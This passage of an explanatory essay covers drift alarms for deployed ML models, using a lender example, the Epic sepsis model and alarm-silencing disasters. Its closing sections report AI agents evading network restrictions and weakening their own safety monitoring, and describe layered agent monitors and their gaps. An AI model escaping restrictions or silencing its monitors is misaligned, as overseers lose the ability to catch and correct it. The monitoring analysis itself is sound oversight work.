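The old sample also hides later problems. If the app breaks and its applications stop arriving, the share of applicants under 30 may fall back to 20 percent. PSI then drops to zero, and the alarm clears even though the app has failed. With a sample of recent applicants as the reference, PSI would normally be close to zero, and the app's failure would raise it to 0.42.

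*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) shows how such alarms can mislead in a test. The researchers took a detector whose reference was frozen at one level of demand and ran it on 45 datasets from a system with no faults. It raised no alarms in the 15 datasets at that level, but it raised alarms in 29 of the 30 datasets at two other levels. Pooling the results gives a false-alarm rate of 64 percent, though the detector was correctly signaling that demand no longer matched its reference.

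An old reference can also make a detector worse at finding real problems. *RankShift* (2026) describes a detector that looks for changes in the mix of categories in a stream of events. Its AUC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen real problem higher than a randomly chosen normal case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On one set of computer logs, the AUC was 0.92 in a test on a random sample, but it fell to 0.70 when the reference came from the first half of the logs and the test covered the second half.

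A detector that keeps firing may be better repaired by letting its threshold adapt than by updating its reference. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) examined detectors for industrial control systems. Four of the detectors flagged about 80 percent of normal readings when the threshold stayed at its original value. Letting the threshold follow recent readings cut this to between 2 and 10 percent, even with the old reference. With that change, one of the four still caught 71 percent of real anomalies, compared with 40 percent when the researchers updated its reference instead. For two others, updating the reference worked better. Diagnosing each detector first, and updating the reference only where the diagnosis called for it, gave an average AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.76 for always updating and 0.75 for never updating.

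Before replacing a reference, a team needs evidence that the change in the model's inputs is harmless. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) tests a rule for deciding when there is enough evidence. The paper's monitor uses changes in the inputs to decide when to check labels, which are expensive. After a harmless change, the original monitor kept checking almost every label. A modified version replaced the reference once it had enough evidence that the model's risk was below the permitted level, and by the end of the runs it was checking less than 1 percent of labels. When the change was harmful, the modified version raised the same alarms as the original in every case the researchers tried.

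The lender will have to wait about a year for evidence that good. If the younger borrowers have repaid as predicted by then, the monitor's owner should install the new sample and record the date and the reason. Replacing the old sample on the second morning would also have stopped the alarm, but the owner would only have been guessing that these borrowers would repay as predicted.

### Does the change do harm?

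Researchers have tried to build detectors that need no labels and ignore harmless changes. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on pretrained models for tables of data, argues that an alarm should get stronger as a change does more harm, regardless of how unfamiliar the new inputs look. Its detector, CALD, was the only one tested that both caught harmful changes on most datasets and did not fire on harmless ones on most datasets.

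In one experiment, the researchers shifted the inputs along the boundary between two classes, which does no harm. CALD raised no alarms on small shifts but did on larger ones. A jump from 20 to 50 percent in the share of young applicants is large, so such a detector might raise an alarm for the lender even if the change is harmless.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a method that provably resists raising alarms on harmless changes, under certain assumptions about how the data have changed. A team without labels may be unable to check those assumptions.

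Monitoring the model's errors doesn't fully solve the problem either. In simulations for *What Changed?* (2026), standard detectors that track errors raised alarms when the inputs had changed but the relation between inputs and outcomes had not. A team would normally respond to such an alarm by retraining the model, which the paper counts as the wrong action.

The lender can get some early evidence of harm from missed first payments, which show up within weeks. If younger borrowers miss them at the usual rate, there is less reason for concern, although some loans will go bad later. If the drift signal repeatedly turns out to be harmless, the monitor's owner should move the alarm to a measure closer to the losses, such as missed payments.

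### Can the right person respond?

If the change is harmful, the lender can at least tighten its lending limits. A company that has let its previous model decay and trained nobody to make the decisions by hand would have no way to reduce its losses. Rewording the alarm or moving its threshold won't help. The system's owner has to create a response, and should have done so before the system went live.

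The lender's design is at fault because the alarm goes to an analyst who can't change the limits. The head of lending can fix this by sending the alarm to the credit-risk manager or by giving the analyst written permission to change the limits temporarily. If the recipient had the authority but too little time to act, the monitor's owner would need an earlier signal or an automatic action.

Naveed and colleagues make a similar point about monitoring in general. A monitor's effectiveness depends on clear responsibilities, a procedure for escalating problems, information about the surroundings, and an organization able to act, as well as on accurate detection.

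### What a drift alarm has to carry

Research on context-aware monitoring examines what information an alarm needs. Context means anything beyond the model's inputs, predictions and labels. In a survey of 94 studies, Leest and colleagues found that companies use a lot of context but organize it badly. Engineers write rules from personal judgement, such as triggering an alarm if the share of premium accounts changes by more than ten percent, and often record the reasons only in chat messages or private notes.

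The survey includes an invented investigation that shows what a responder needs. A company notices that it is sending 22 percent more offers to customers at risk of leaving. Labels arrive a month late, so nobody can check the model's accuracy. The model was retrained four days earlier, so it is unlikely to be outdated, but the data show that customers have become less active.

The team first looks for a cause outside the company. The customers' ages haven't changed and there was no public holiday. A rival's advertising campaign would probably affect some groups more than others, but activity has fallen in every group. So the team traces the activity data to its source and finds a message about a software update. The new version records the length of each visit in a new field and leaves the old field empty for about 35 percent of events. The pipeline has been discarding those visits. When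 the team reruns the calculation on data from before the update, activity and offers return to normal.

Almost none of the evidence in this example came from a drift statistic, so a useful alarm for the lender would include more than a PSI value. It should show which feature moved, how far, and in which groups of applicants, along with the dates of the two samples. It should also show when the overnight job last succeeded, what software changed recently, and any known event such as a holiday or the launch of the app. The credit-risk manager would also want to see how many loans the lender has approved since the change, because this affects how urgent the problem is.

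All this takes work to maintain, and there is little evidence yet of how much it helps. The survey calls for empirical evaluation. Naveed and colleagues found no source that covers an entire production system, so a team that follows published methods will probably still have to search the parts they don't cover by hand.

### Is a missing response always a design fault?

ISA defines an alarm by the response it requires, so an alarm without a response is faulty by definition, and a team that follows the standard will remove it from the operator's list. This is right if the alarm is false or the condition is harmless. But if the condition is harmful and nobody can respond, the alarm may be the only part of the process that works, and removing it hides the harm.

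The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), is the best-known case of people gradually coming to accept a true warning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets to keep hot gas from escaping. From 1981 on, engineers who inspected the boosters after flights sometimes found that gas had damaged the rings, although the design called for no damage. Each time, the engineers analysed the damage, concluded that the remaining margin was enough, and accepted the risk for the next flight.

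They came to expect damage that had once surprised them, and slightly worse damage then seemed acceptable too. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In 1985 NASA made the seals a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for flight after flight, much as the lender's analyst closes the drift alarm every morning. On 28 January 1986, after an unusually cold night, a joint failed and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

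Vaughan's account is disturbing because the engineers and managers mostly followed their rules. They examined the warning repeatedly and explained it away, without switching it off or hiding it.

A defender of the alarm standards could fairly reply that the O-ring damage was actionable all along, because NASA could have stopped flying and redesigned the joint, as it did after the accident. When asked whether a response exists, people in organizations tend to consider only the responses within their own budget and authority. A machine-learning team may report that nothing can be done when it means that nothing can be done without stopping the product. The question should therefore go to someone who can stop the product.

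The *Challenger* example also benefits from hindsight. Complex systems have many recurring faults that people study, accept and never regret accepting. A team that treated every standing alarm as a coming disaster could not keep anything running. The evidence for accepting a fault matters more than how often people have accepted it.

By itself, a persistent alarm shows only that the measured value still differs from the reference and that nothing anyone has done has brought it back. It doesn't show whether the measurement is right, whether the condition is harmful, or whether today's cause is the same as last month's.

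*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) classifies alarms by when they fire. The first alarm within a set period after a change is a true detection, later alarms in that period are repeats, and any alarm outside the period is false. If the period were 14 days, the lender's first 14 daily alarms would be one detection and 13 repeats, and the fifteenth would be false, although nothing had changed overnight. The rule works for a benchmark because researchers know when each change happened. A team with a live system doesn't know this, so it can't judge whether an alarm is false by how long it has been firing.

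A long period without disaster is weak evidence of safety, too. Before *Challenger*'s last launch, 24 shuttle flights had ended safely. If every flight had carried a 1 in 10 risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been 0.9^24, or 8 percent. The lender's thirty mornings without a visible loss are almost no evidence of safety, because defaults take about a year to appear.

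Software can normalize deviance without anyone deciding to accept it. After an alarm, the monitor in *What Changed?* replaces its reference with recent data so that the same change doesn't keep setting it off. It also identifies the type of change, so the team has something to act on. But if nobody acts on the first alarm, the monitor may never raise another, because the harmful condition has become the new reference. A reference that moves forward every day is riskier, since it can shift along with a slow decline and never trigger an alarm.

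A team can guard against this by also keeping a fixed baseline of the model's losses from when it was known to work. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* uses such a baseline, the model's average loss under conditions where it performs satisfactorily.

The standards are therefore right that an alarm without a response is a sign of a fault, but the fault may lie outside the alarm. Once a team has shown that the signal is false or the condition is harmless, it can delete or repair the alarm. If the condition is harmful, the team should redirect the alarm from people who can't act on it to someone who can. The alarm should stay on record until the harm ends, even if only interim measures are possible for now.

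### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have also had to investigate problems with an AI alarm. In 2018, Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released a model to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. With the threshold at 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18 percent). It caught 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709 (67 percent), so only 12 percent of the stays with alerts involved sepsis (its precision). Its AUC was 0.63.

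Epic had reported much better results, so the measurement was the first point of dispute. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic used a different definition of when sepsis begins, but that its analysis was not wrong. Epic relied on billing codes, which the researcher considers too imprecise to be useful to patients or hospitals.

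The inputs were also a problem because the model used antibiotics as a predictor, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, cites research in which the model's reported success rate fell from 87 percent to 53 percent when the test used only data from before staff ordered a blood culture.

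The reference was also old, since Epic developed the model on patients treated in three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. In 2020 the patients changed abruptly. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first case of COVID-19. Patient numbers fell by 35 percent, but daily alerts rose by 43 percent, from 953 to 1,363. Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained of too many.

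Those extra alerts may have been accurate, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker on average. But many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections. COVID-19 is caused by a virus, so even an accurate alert could have led staff to an unsuitable response.

Sepsis is harmful, and in normal times doctors have theוmeans and authority to treat it with antibiotics and fluids. But they often lacked an alert that gave them new information in time. Only 183 of the 843 cases that the model caught in the 2021 validation were patients who had not received timely antibiotics, or about one for every 38 stays with an alert. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the model in two emergency departments and found a median warning time of zero minutes.

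So the alarm was mainly at fault, and Epic and the hospitals had to correct it. Unlike the O-ring damage, sepsis would have remained visible without the alert, because doctors were already treating most of the cases the model found.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can tune on their own patients and which addresses some earlier problems with the method. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They set each system's threshold so that the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases. Precision was then 13 to 26 percent, compared with 7 to 14 percent for the original model at the same detection rate. The median warning time ranged from 1.9 to 10.3 hours, which is long enough to examine a patient and start treatment.

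Two other evaluations ran the second version silently, so staff never saw the scores. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained it on local patients. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, used it without local training. The results for whole hospital visits were:

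| Evaluation | Version | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2021 | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | 2, tuned locally | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2, trained locally | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2, not tuned | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the patients, thresholds and definitions of sepsis differ. Still, the second version is clearly better at telling patients with sepsis from those without, and it seems to depend less on what doctors already suspect. Dutta and colleagues found no drop in AUC when they used only scores from before staff ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate test, another early sign that doctors suspect sepsis.

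Most alerts are still false, largely because only a few percent of visits involve sepsis. The right threshold also varies a lot between hospitals. To catch 60 percent of cases, one health system in the 2026 validation needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37. A hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could easily miss many cases or send its staff too many alerts.

The evaluations differ on muting the model for eight hours after each alert. Muting would have substantially reduced the number of alerts in the four health systems. Wong and colleagues recommend such strategies, though they note that silencing doesn't make alerts more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues judged each prediction separately, muting reduced the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, close to guessing. They think an early false alert often silenced the model just before sepsis began. Their figure may exaggerate the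 danger if staff watch a patient closely after the first alert, but if staff dismiss that alert, muting could leave them without a warning when sepsis begins.

By August 2025, 95 health care organizations were using the second version, and more than 100 were still using the original. By then, the original's faults had been public for four years and its replacement had been available for almost three. At the organizations still using the original, the next correction is up to the managers who decide which model to run.

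## Handling a real problem that nobody can yet fix

Suppose the lender's team works through these questions and finds that the alarm has detected a real problem. The largest employer in a district called Eastfield has closed. More people there are applying for loans, and for larger ones, which set off the drift alarm. The model keeps approving these applications, and the repayment records needed to retrain it won't be available for about a year.

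The lender has some early evidence of the harm. The first payment on each loan is due after two weeks. Of the 300 people who borrowed in the first 15 days of the alarm, 24 missed that payment, when about nine would be normal. Eighteen of the 24 live in Eastfield, although only 75 of the 300 loans went there. The lender estimates that it is making one extra bad loan a day, at a cost of $1,000 each.

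The drift alarm will fire correctly every morning for a year without giving the lender any new information. The team should replace it with a problem record, a document that specifies an owner, a deadline, what the lender will do in the meantime, and a new alarm that goes off only if the situation gets worse.

### Interim measures

An interim measure reduces the harm without removing its cause. Teams that run AI systems usually have four to choose from.

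The first option is to return to an earlier model. This works well when a new version caused the problem, such as when the agent service's latest release starts refusing legitimate tasks. It would not help the lender, because the earlier model also learned from borrowers who still had their jobs.

A team can also narrow what the system may do. The lender could stop lending in Eastfield, and the agent service could let its agents read files but not make payments. The team has to know where the harm occurs, or it may restrict the wrong thing.

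Sending cases to people helps if they can get information the model doesn't have. A loan officer, for example, can ask an applicant for last week's payslip. The main constraint is the number of cases. The lender would have to check five Eastfield loans a day, which is easy. If the agent service sent 1 percent of its million daily sessions to reviewers at ten minutes each, it would need more than 200 people working eight-hour days.

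The last measure is to pause the system, which stops the harm even if nobody understands the cause. OpenAI uses flags from its misalignment monitors to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a training run. In September 2026 it stopped training its most advanced models after an agent got around network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, the company added two independent blocks, either of which should prevent a repeat. It also decided to start a new run with extra testing rather than resume training the model involved. A pause needs conditions like these for ending it, because otherwise the team will probably restart the system when the pressure becomes strong enough, whether or not anything has changed.

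### When pausing does harm

Pausing a deployed system can immediately hurt the people who depend on it, whereas pausing a training run delays research. The team therefore has to compare the harm each measure prevents with the harm it causes. The table shows this comparison for one day at the lender, leaving out ordinary defaults. It assumes that a good loan earns $150, a loan officer's check costs $40, and the checks catch 80 percent of the extra bad loans.

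| Measure | Losses avoided | Cost of the measure | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Return to the earlier model | $0 | $200 in worse decisions elsewhere | –$200 |
| Stop lending in Eastfield | $1,000 | $600 in profit on four good loans | $400 |
| Have loan officers check Eastfield approvals | $800 | $200 | $600 |
| Pause all lending | $1,000 | $2,850 in profit on 19 good loans | –$1,850 |

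Checking the Eastfield loans is the best choice. Pausing all lending would be worse than doing nothing unless extra bad loans rose to about three a day.

The table counts only the lender's money. Someone who gets a loan they can't repay is worse off too, and so is a creditworthy applicant who can't get one. Refusing a whole district may also break laws against discrimination in lending. All of this strengthens the case for individual checks. The 80 percent is the least reliable number because it is a guess, but the lender can test it within a month.

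How much harm a pause does depends on what people would do without the system. When Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts in 2020, doctors could still examine patients and treat infections. A lender whose staff have forgotten how to assess an application would have a much worse fallback.

The decision also depends on which harm can be undone. If an agent might be copying customers' data, the team running the agent service should pause first and investigate afterwards, even if its estimates are rough, because it can't get the data back but can run most delayed tasks tomorrow. It can often limit the disruption by pausing only the agents that have access to customer data. If both pausing and continuing could do permanent harm, as they could with a system that dispatches ambulances, the team needs a tested fallback before it switches anything off.

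### The lender's record

The lender's complete record might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Problem | The model approves too many bad loans in Eastfield |
| Opened | 6 October 2026, after 30 daily drift alarms |
| Cause | Eastfield's largest employer has closed, and the model treats stated incomes there as secure |
| Evidence | 18 of 75 new Eastfield borrowers missed their first payment; two would be normal |
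| Harm | About one extra bad loan, or $1,000, a day |
| Obstacle to a fix | Repayment records for these loans start to arrive in September 2027 |
| Owner | The credit-risk manager, who can change lending limits and assign loan officers |
| Interim measure | From 7 October, a loan officer confirms that each Eastfield applicant has a job before the loan goes out |
| Next decision | 5 November 2026: renew, change or end the measure |
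| Permanent fix | By 15 January 2027, test a model that uses current employment as an input; by 29 October 2027, retrain on the new repayment records |
| Old alarm | Shelve the drift checks on district and loan size until 5 November; keep the other 48 running |
| New alarm | Alert the owner if, in any 15-day period, 15 borrowers outside Eastfield or 12 in Eastfield miss their first payment |
| Response | Outside Eastfield: tighten lending limits everywhere that day. In Eastfield: stop lending there |
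| Close when | The retrained model is in use and Eastfield's missed payments have been normal for three months |
| Approved by | The head of lending |

The date of the next decision depends on when evidence will be available. By 5 November, everyone who borrowed in the first 15 days of the new checks will have reached their first payment date, so the owner can see whether the checks work.

Each threshold for the new alarm is set where the lender would do something different. In a normal 15-day period, about seven borrowers outside Eastfield miss their first payment. If they do so independently, and the lender checks once every 15 days, the number would reach 15 by chance alone about once in ten years.

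Keeping a record like this can also lead people to accept the problem. NASA recorded the damage to the O-rings and formally waived its own launch constraint before each flight. To make this less likely, the lender should require whoever renews the record to report how much harm has occurred since the last renewal, and require someone more senior to approve a second renewal. If nobody renews the record on 5 November, the old alarm should resume and go to the head of lending as well as the owner.

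### Rules for retraining, alerting or rolling back

A team could automate part of this decision. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of rules called RAR for a model whose accuracy may be falling. RAR can retrain the model, raise an alert and wait, or return to the previous model, whereas most research on drift assumes that the response is to retrain.

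RAR retrains only if three conditions, or gates, are met. A drift detector such as ADWIN must have signalled a change. Labels must be available for enough records, by default 70 percent (1,890) of the 2,700 that follow the estimated start of the change. The model's accuracy must also have fallen by at least 5 percentage points. RAR measures the fall against a period that ends 200 records before the estimated start, because drift takes time to detect and the records just before the estimate may already be affected.

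If there is drift but one of the other two gates fails, RAR enters its alert state, in which it records an alert, keeps the current model running and monitors more closely for a while. RAR retrains if enough labels arrive while the drift signal is still active and accuracy has fallen far enough. It can also raise an alert without a drift signal if accuracy slips slightly or the input data look doubtful.

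A retrained model then goes through a trial, which software engineers call a canary. The model first handles one case in five until 300 of its cases have labels, then every case until 600 more have labels. During the second stage, the old model makes predictions in the background for comparison. RAR rolls back to the old model if the new one is clearly less accurate, does worse than always guessing the most common outcome, or is receiving corrupted data.

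After a rollback, RAR blocks retraining for a time that depends on the cause. If the data were corrupted, the block lasts until 200 records in a row are clean or a time limit runs out. If the new model was bad, the block is shorter, and a severe drop in accuracy can override it.

Sadeghian and colleagues tested RAR on 13 data streams. Eight were real, including electricity prices and flight delays, and five were real streams with artificial changes or faults added. Labels arrived 800 records late. Each policy scored a point for every correct prediction and lost points for retraining, alerts and rollbacks.

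They expected RAR never to do meaningfully worse than simpler policies, but it often did. When each retrain counted as one wrong prediction, either retraining on a fixed schedule or retraining at every drift signal scored highest on every stream, counting one tie. RAR did better when the penalty for retraining was high. On four streams, it beat both of those policies and doing nothing over some range of penalties. That range ran from 41 to 1,013 wrong predictions per retrain on one stream, and began between 146 and 237 on the other three.

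A simpler method retrained at a drift signal only if the expected gain in accuracy outweighed the penalty for retraining. It beat RAR on 10 of the 13 streams when the penalty was equivalent to ten wrong predictions or fewer, and on seven when it was equivalent to 1,000.

The rollbacks were disappointing. In a test on a stream of about 539,000 records with subtly corrupted data, RAR rolled back after the corruption began in 22 of 30 runs, as intended. It still scored about 25,800 points lower than the policy that retrained at every drift signal. Switching off the trial, and therefore the rollbacks, raised RAR's score on 11 of the 13 streams when the penalty for retraining was low. Many of the models RAR rejected would have been improvements.

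RAR was much better at avoiding needless retraining. Over 30 runs on a stream with one sudden artificial change, it retrained 60 times before the change, compared with 510 for the policy that retrained at every signal. Some of those early retrains may have been justified, because the underlying data had real drift too. On a stream with almost no drift, RAR never retrained, while the scheduled policy retrained 379 times with no gain in accuracy.

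The experiments provide less evidence about the alert state, which matters most to the lender. One comparison policy could only raise alerts. It made the same predictions as doing nothing and scored slightly lower, because each alert carried a penalty and led to no action. Sadeghian and colleagues planned to test RAR without its alerts but did not run that experiment, so the value of the alerts is unknown. Their logs also leave out the time of each alert, so nobody can check whether the same alert kept repeating.

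The whole study was also limited to tabular streams with a category to predict, errors that all counted equally, and a fixed label delay. The best settings varied from stream to stream. Of 21 changes to the settings, 10 helped on one group of streams and hurt on another. A team should therefore test RAR on its own past data before relying on it.

The lender's long wait for labels would be a serious problem. With RAR's default settings and 20 loans a day, collecting 1,890 labels would take 15 months. Each stage of the trial would then take another year or more, so the whole cycle would last about three and a half years. During the first 15 months, RAR would be in its alert state and the old model would still be approving loans in Eastfield. The lender could use RAR's gates to decide when it is safe to retrain, but the alert would also have to open a problem record with an interim measure.

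Sadeghian and colleagues warn that in fields such as credit, an automatic rollback can silently restore a model whose known faults prompted the retraining. They recommend keeping a person involved in these decisions. In the lender's case, that person should be the owner of the problem record.

### Four ways to quiet an alarm

Once the record exists, the lender can silence the old alarm. Plant engineers distinguish four ways to do this. Acknowledging an alarm confirms that someone has seen it. Shelving hides it for a limited time. Suppression by design hides it automatically under conditions engineers defined in advance, such as when a pump is off. Taking an alarm out of service removes it from use while someone repairs or tests the equipment.

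OPC Foundation's *Alarms*, a specification for industrial software, has separate states for shelving, which an operator sets, and suppression, which the system sets. The distinction matters because an operator can forget a shelved alarm, and a badly written suppression rule can hide an alarm that nobody chose to hide. The controls below are suggestions for teams that run AI systems.

| Action | Who approves it | Time limit | What to log |
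|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge | The responder | None, because the alarm stays visible | Who saw it and when |
| Shelve | The responder for low priorities, the alarm's owner for others | Hours, or the next decision date if there is a problem record | Who, why, and when it comes back |
| Suppress by design | The people who approved the alarm, after a test | Ends when the defined condition ends; review the rule every year | The rule, and each time it switches on or off |
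| Take out of service | The owner of the monitored system | The expected date of repair | The fault, the substitute protection, and the test before the alarm returns |

The right choice depends on why the alarm is standing. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) lists the common causes of alarms that last more than 24 hours. If the equipment is broken, someone should take the alarm out of service until the repair. If the alarm limit should change with the operating state, engineers can suppress the alarm in the states where it is irrelevant. Another cause on the list is corrective action that doesn't work, which is the lender's situation.

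The lender should shelve the alarm, with the expiry date in the problem record. Acknowledging it would not stop it from going off again the next morning. The check isn't broken, so there is no reason to take it out of service, and a suppression rule for Eastfield would have no natural end. The lender should shelve only the two checks that the record explains, because a fault in any of the other 48 features would be a different problem.

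### The altitude warning at Guam

The airport on Guam had a system that warned air traffic controllers when an aircraft within 55 nautical miles of the radar was too low. Controllers thought it gave too many false warnings, so the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) installed software that blocked every warning within 54 miles. That left a ring one mile wide, less than 4 percent of the original area, which did not include the approach to the runway.

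The FAA intended the block, which began in February 1995, to be temporary, but it stayed in place despite several chances to remove it. That July, FAA inspectors noted it in a report as information only, so nobody had to follow up. New software arrived in April 1996 with the same block. A second inspection report, in April 1997, did not mention the block.

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 descended too early on a night approach and hit a hill about three miles from the airport. The FAA's account of the accident, *Boeing 747-300*, reports that 228 of the 254 people on board died. Investigators found that the probable cause was the crew's poor handling of the approach. They listed the block on the warning system as a contributing factor, and the FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022) includes their conclusion that the agency's quality assurance for the system was inadequate.

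A simulation showed that with its original settings, the system would have given a warning 64 seconds before the crash. The warning would have gone to a radar controller, who would have had to call the airport tower, and the tower would then have had to call the crew. Investigators concluded that there was enough time. This is plausible but not certain, because the radar controller had stopped monitoring the flight after handing it over to the tower, though the blocked system would at least have sounded an audible warning.

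Seventeen days after the crash, the FAA had the system fully working again with adjusted settings, and controllers then got about 18 nuisance alarms a day. So the FAA could probably have reduced the false warnings without blocking the true ones. The temporary block had no expiry date, and nobody had to justify keeping it.

### The silent alarms on Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from an oil well exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico, and 11 people died. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) describes how the crew had set some gas detectors to an "inhibited" mode so that false alarms would not wake people. In this mode, the detectors still reported gas to a control panel, but no alarm sounded.

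The rig's chief electronics technician, Michael Williams, testified in July 2010 that he had discovered this about a year earlier. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says* (2010), he complained about it repeatedly, the last time three days before the disaster.

There was a reasonable case for the practice. gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* points out that smoke in the welding shop or steam from a shower could set off a detector, and that the bridge would still see the signal. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled* reports that Transocean, the rig's owner, responded to the testimony with statements from crew members who had heard alarms.

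The arrangement depended on someone at the control panel knowing what to do. On the night of the explosion, gas alarms reached the bridge, but the crew did not sound the general alarm after two detectors went off, even though their procedure required it. Nobody shut down the engines either, and the bridge crew had no training or procedure for deciding when to do so. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions around the engine rooms.

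A general alarm might not have saved lives, because the crew members on the drill floor probably died in the first explosions. Even so, the crew had replaced an automatic alarm with a human decision without making sure someone was ready to make it. Silencing had also become routine elsewhere on the rig. The crew had bypassed a system meant to cut electrical power if the ventilation failed, and the chief electrician had been told that it had "been in bypass for five years".

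### Who may silence an alarm

People at least chose to silence the alarms on Guam and on Deepwater Horizon. But in October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its AI agents had silenced safety monitoring after misreading routine instructions as permission, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

Permission to silence an alarm therefore has to be explicit. It should name the alarm, the person who approved the silence and the time the silence ends, and the alarm system should reject any request without all three. A general instruction about a task should not count as permission. An agent should also be technically unable to change the alarms that monitor its own work, because a rule that depends on how the agent interprets its instructions can fail in the same way. If the lender used an agent to maintain its data, for example, the agent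 could ask the credit-risk manager to shelve a drift check, but only the manager's account could do so.

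## Turning flags on AI agents into human responses

The lender can assign its one daily drift alarm to one owner, but the agent service gets 1,000 flags a day, each about a different session and nearly all false. It has to decide which flags a person should see, which justify waking someone, and what should happen if nobody answers. OpenAI has published how it handles these questions for its own agents, including some it has not solved.

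### The first five months

In March 2026, OpenAI reported on a monitor that checks the coding agents its own staff use. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor had run for five months and covered tens of millions of trajectories, which are step-by-step records of what an agent did. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alarms, and OpenAI's safety and security teams reviewed them. No real conversation triggered the highest-severity alarm, which is meant for rare and serious behaviour such as an agent coherently scheming against its developer.

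A thousand alarms in five months is about seven a day, which a small team can read carefully. Ordinary work produced fewer, because many of the alarms came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately provoke bad behaviour. If the total was 30 million trajectories, the monitor raised an alarm on one in 30,000. At the agent service's rate of one flag in 1,000, OpenAI's reviewers would have had 200 flags a day.

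These figures show the reviewers' workload but give little information about what the monitor missed. OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. That is mildly reassuring, but employees report what they happen to notice, and a monitor probably catches the same obvious cases easily.

The monitor raised no top-severity alarms in 30 million trajectories. If it would have caught every top-severity case, this suggests a true rate below about one in 10 million (with 95 percent confidence). If it would have caught only one case in ten, the limit rises to one in a million. Both limits apply only to coding work by OpenAI's staff.

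### Four layers of checking

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI described a much larger system that covers training runs, evaluations and everyday internal use. Two press reports, in Diario TI and NDTV Profit, describe four layers. The early layers check a lot of activity using little computing power, while the later ones use more computing power on fewer cases.

| Layer | What does the checking | What it examines |
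|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes | Patterns in the model's internal activity |
| 1 | A language model acting as reviewer | The agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use |
| 2 | Investigating agents | The agent's full history, with code run in isolation to test the evidence |
| 3 | Automated investigation | The agent's record compared with network logs and other outside data |

A language model computes numbers, called activations, as it works. A probe is a small classifier that checks them for worrying patterns. OpenAI tunes its probes to catch as many cases as possible and accepts the false alarms that result. It is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends the next layer of monitoring a random 5 percent of the activity they don't flag.

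The agent service can use its own numbers to estimate what such a sample would achieve. Suppose its probes flag 2 percent of the day's million sessions, including eight of the ten with real problems. That sends 20,000 sessions to Layer 1. The random sample adds 5 percent of the other 980,000, or 49,000 sessions, so most of the reviewer's work comes from the sample. The probes miss two problem sessions a day, and the sample includes one of these every ten days on average.

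The sample is therefore a poor safety net, but it lets the service estimate how many problems the probes miss, which it couldn't do from the probes' flags alone. If the reviewer found ten problems in the sample over 100 days and overlooked none, the probes probably missed about 200 in that time.

At OpenAI, some work skips the probes and goes straight to Layer 1. This includes internal use of Codex, the company's coding agent, and frontier reinforcement learning, in which its most advanced models practise tasks and receive a reward for success.

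The Layer 1 reviewer looks for deception, unauthorized actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. It sees the same context the agent had when it acted, including the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before acting).

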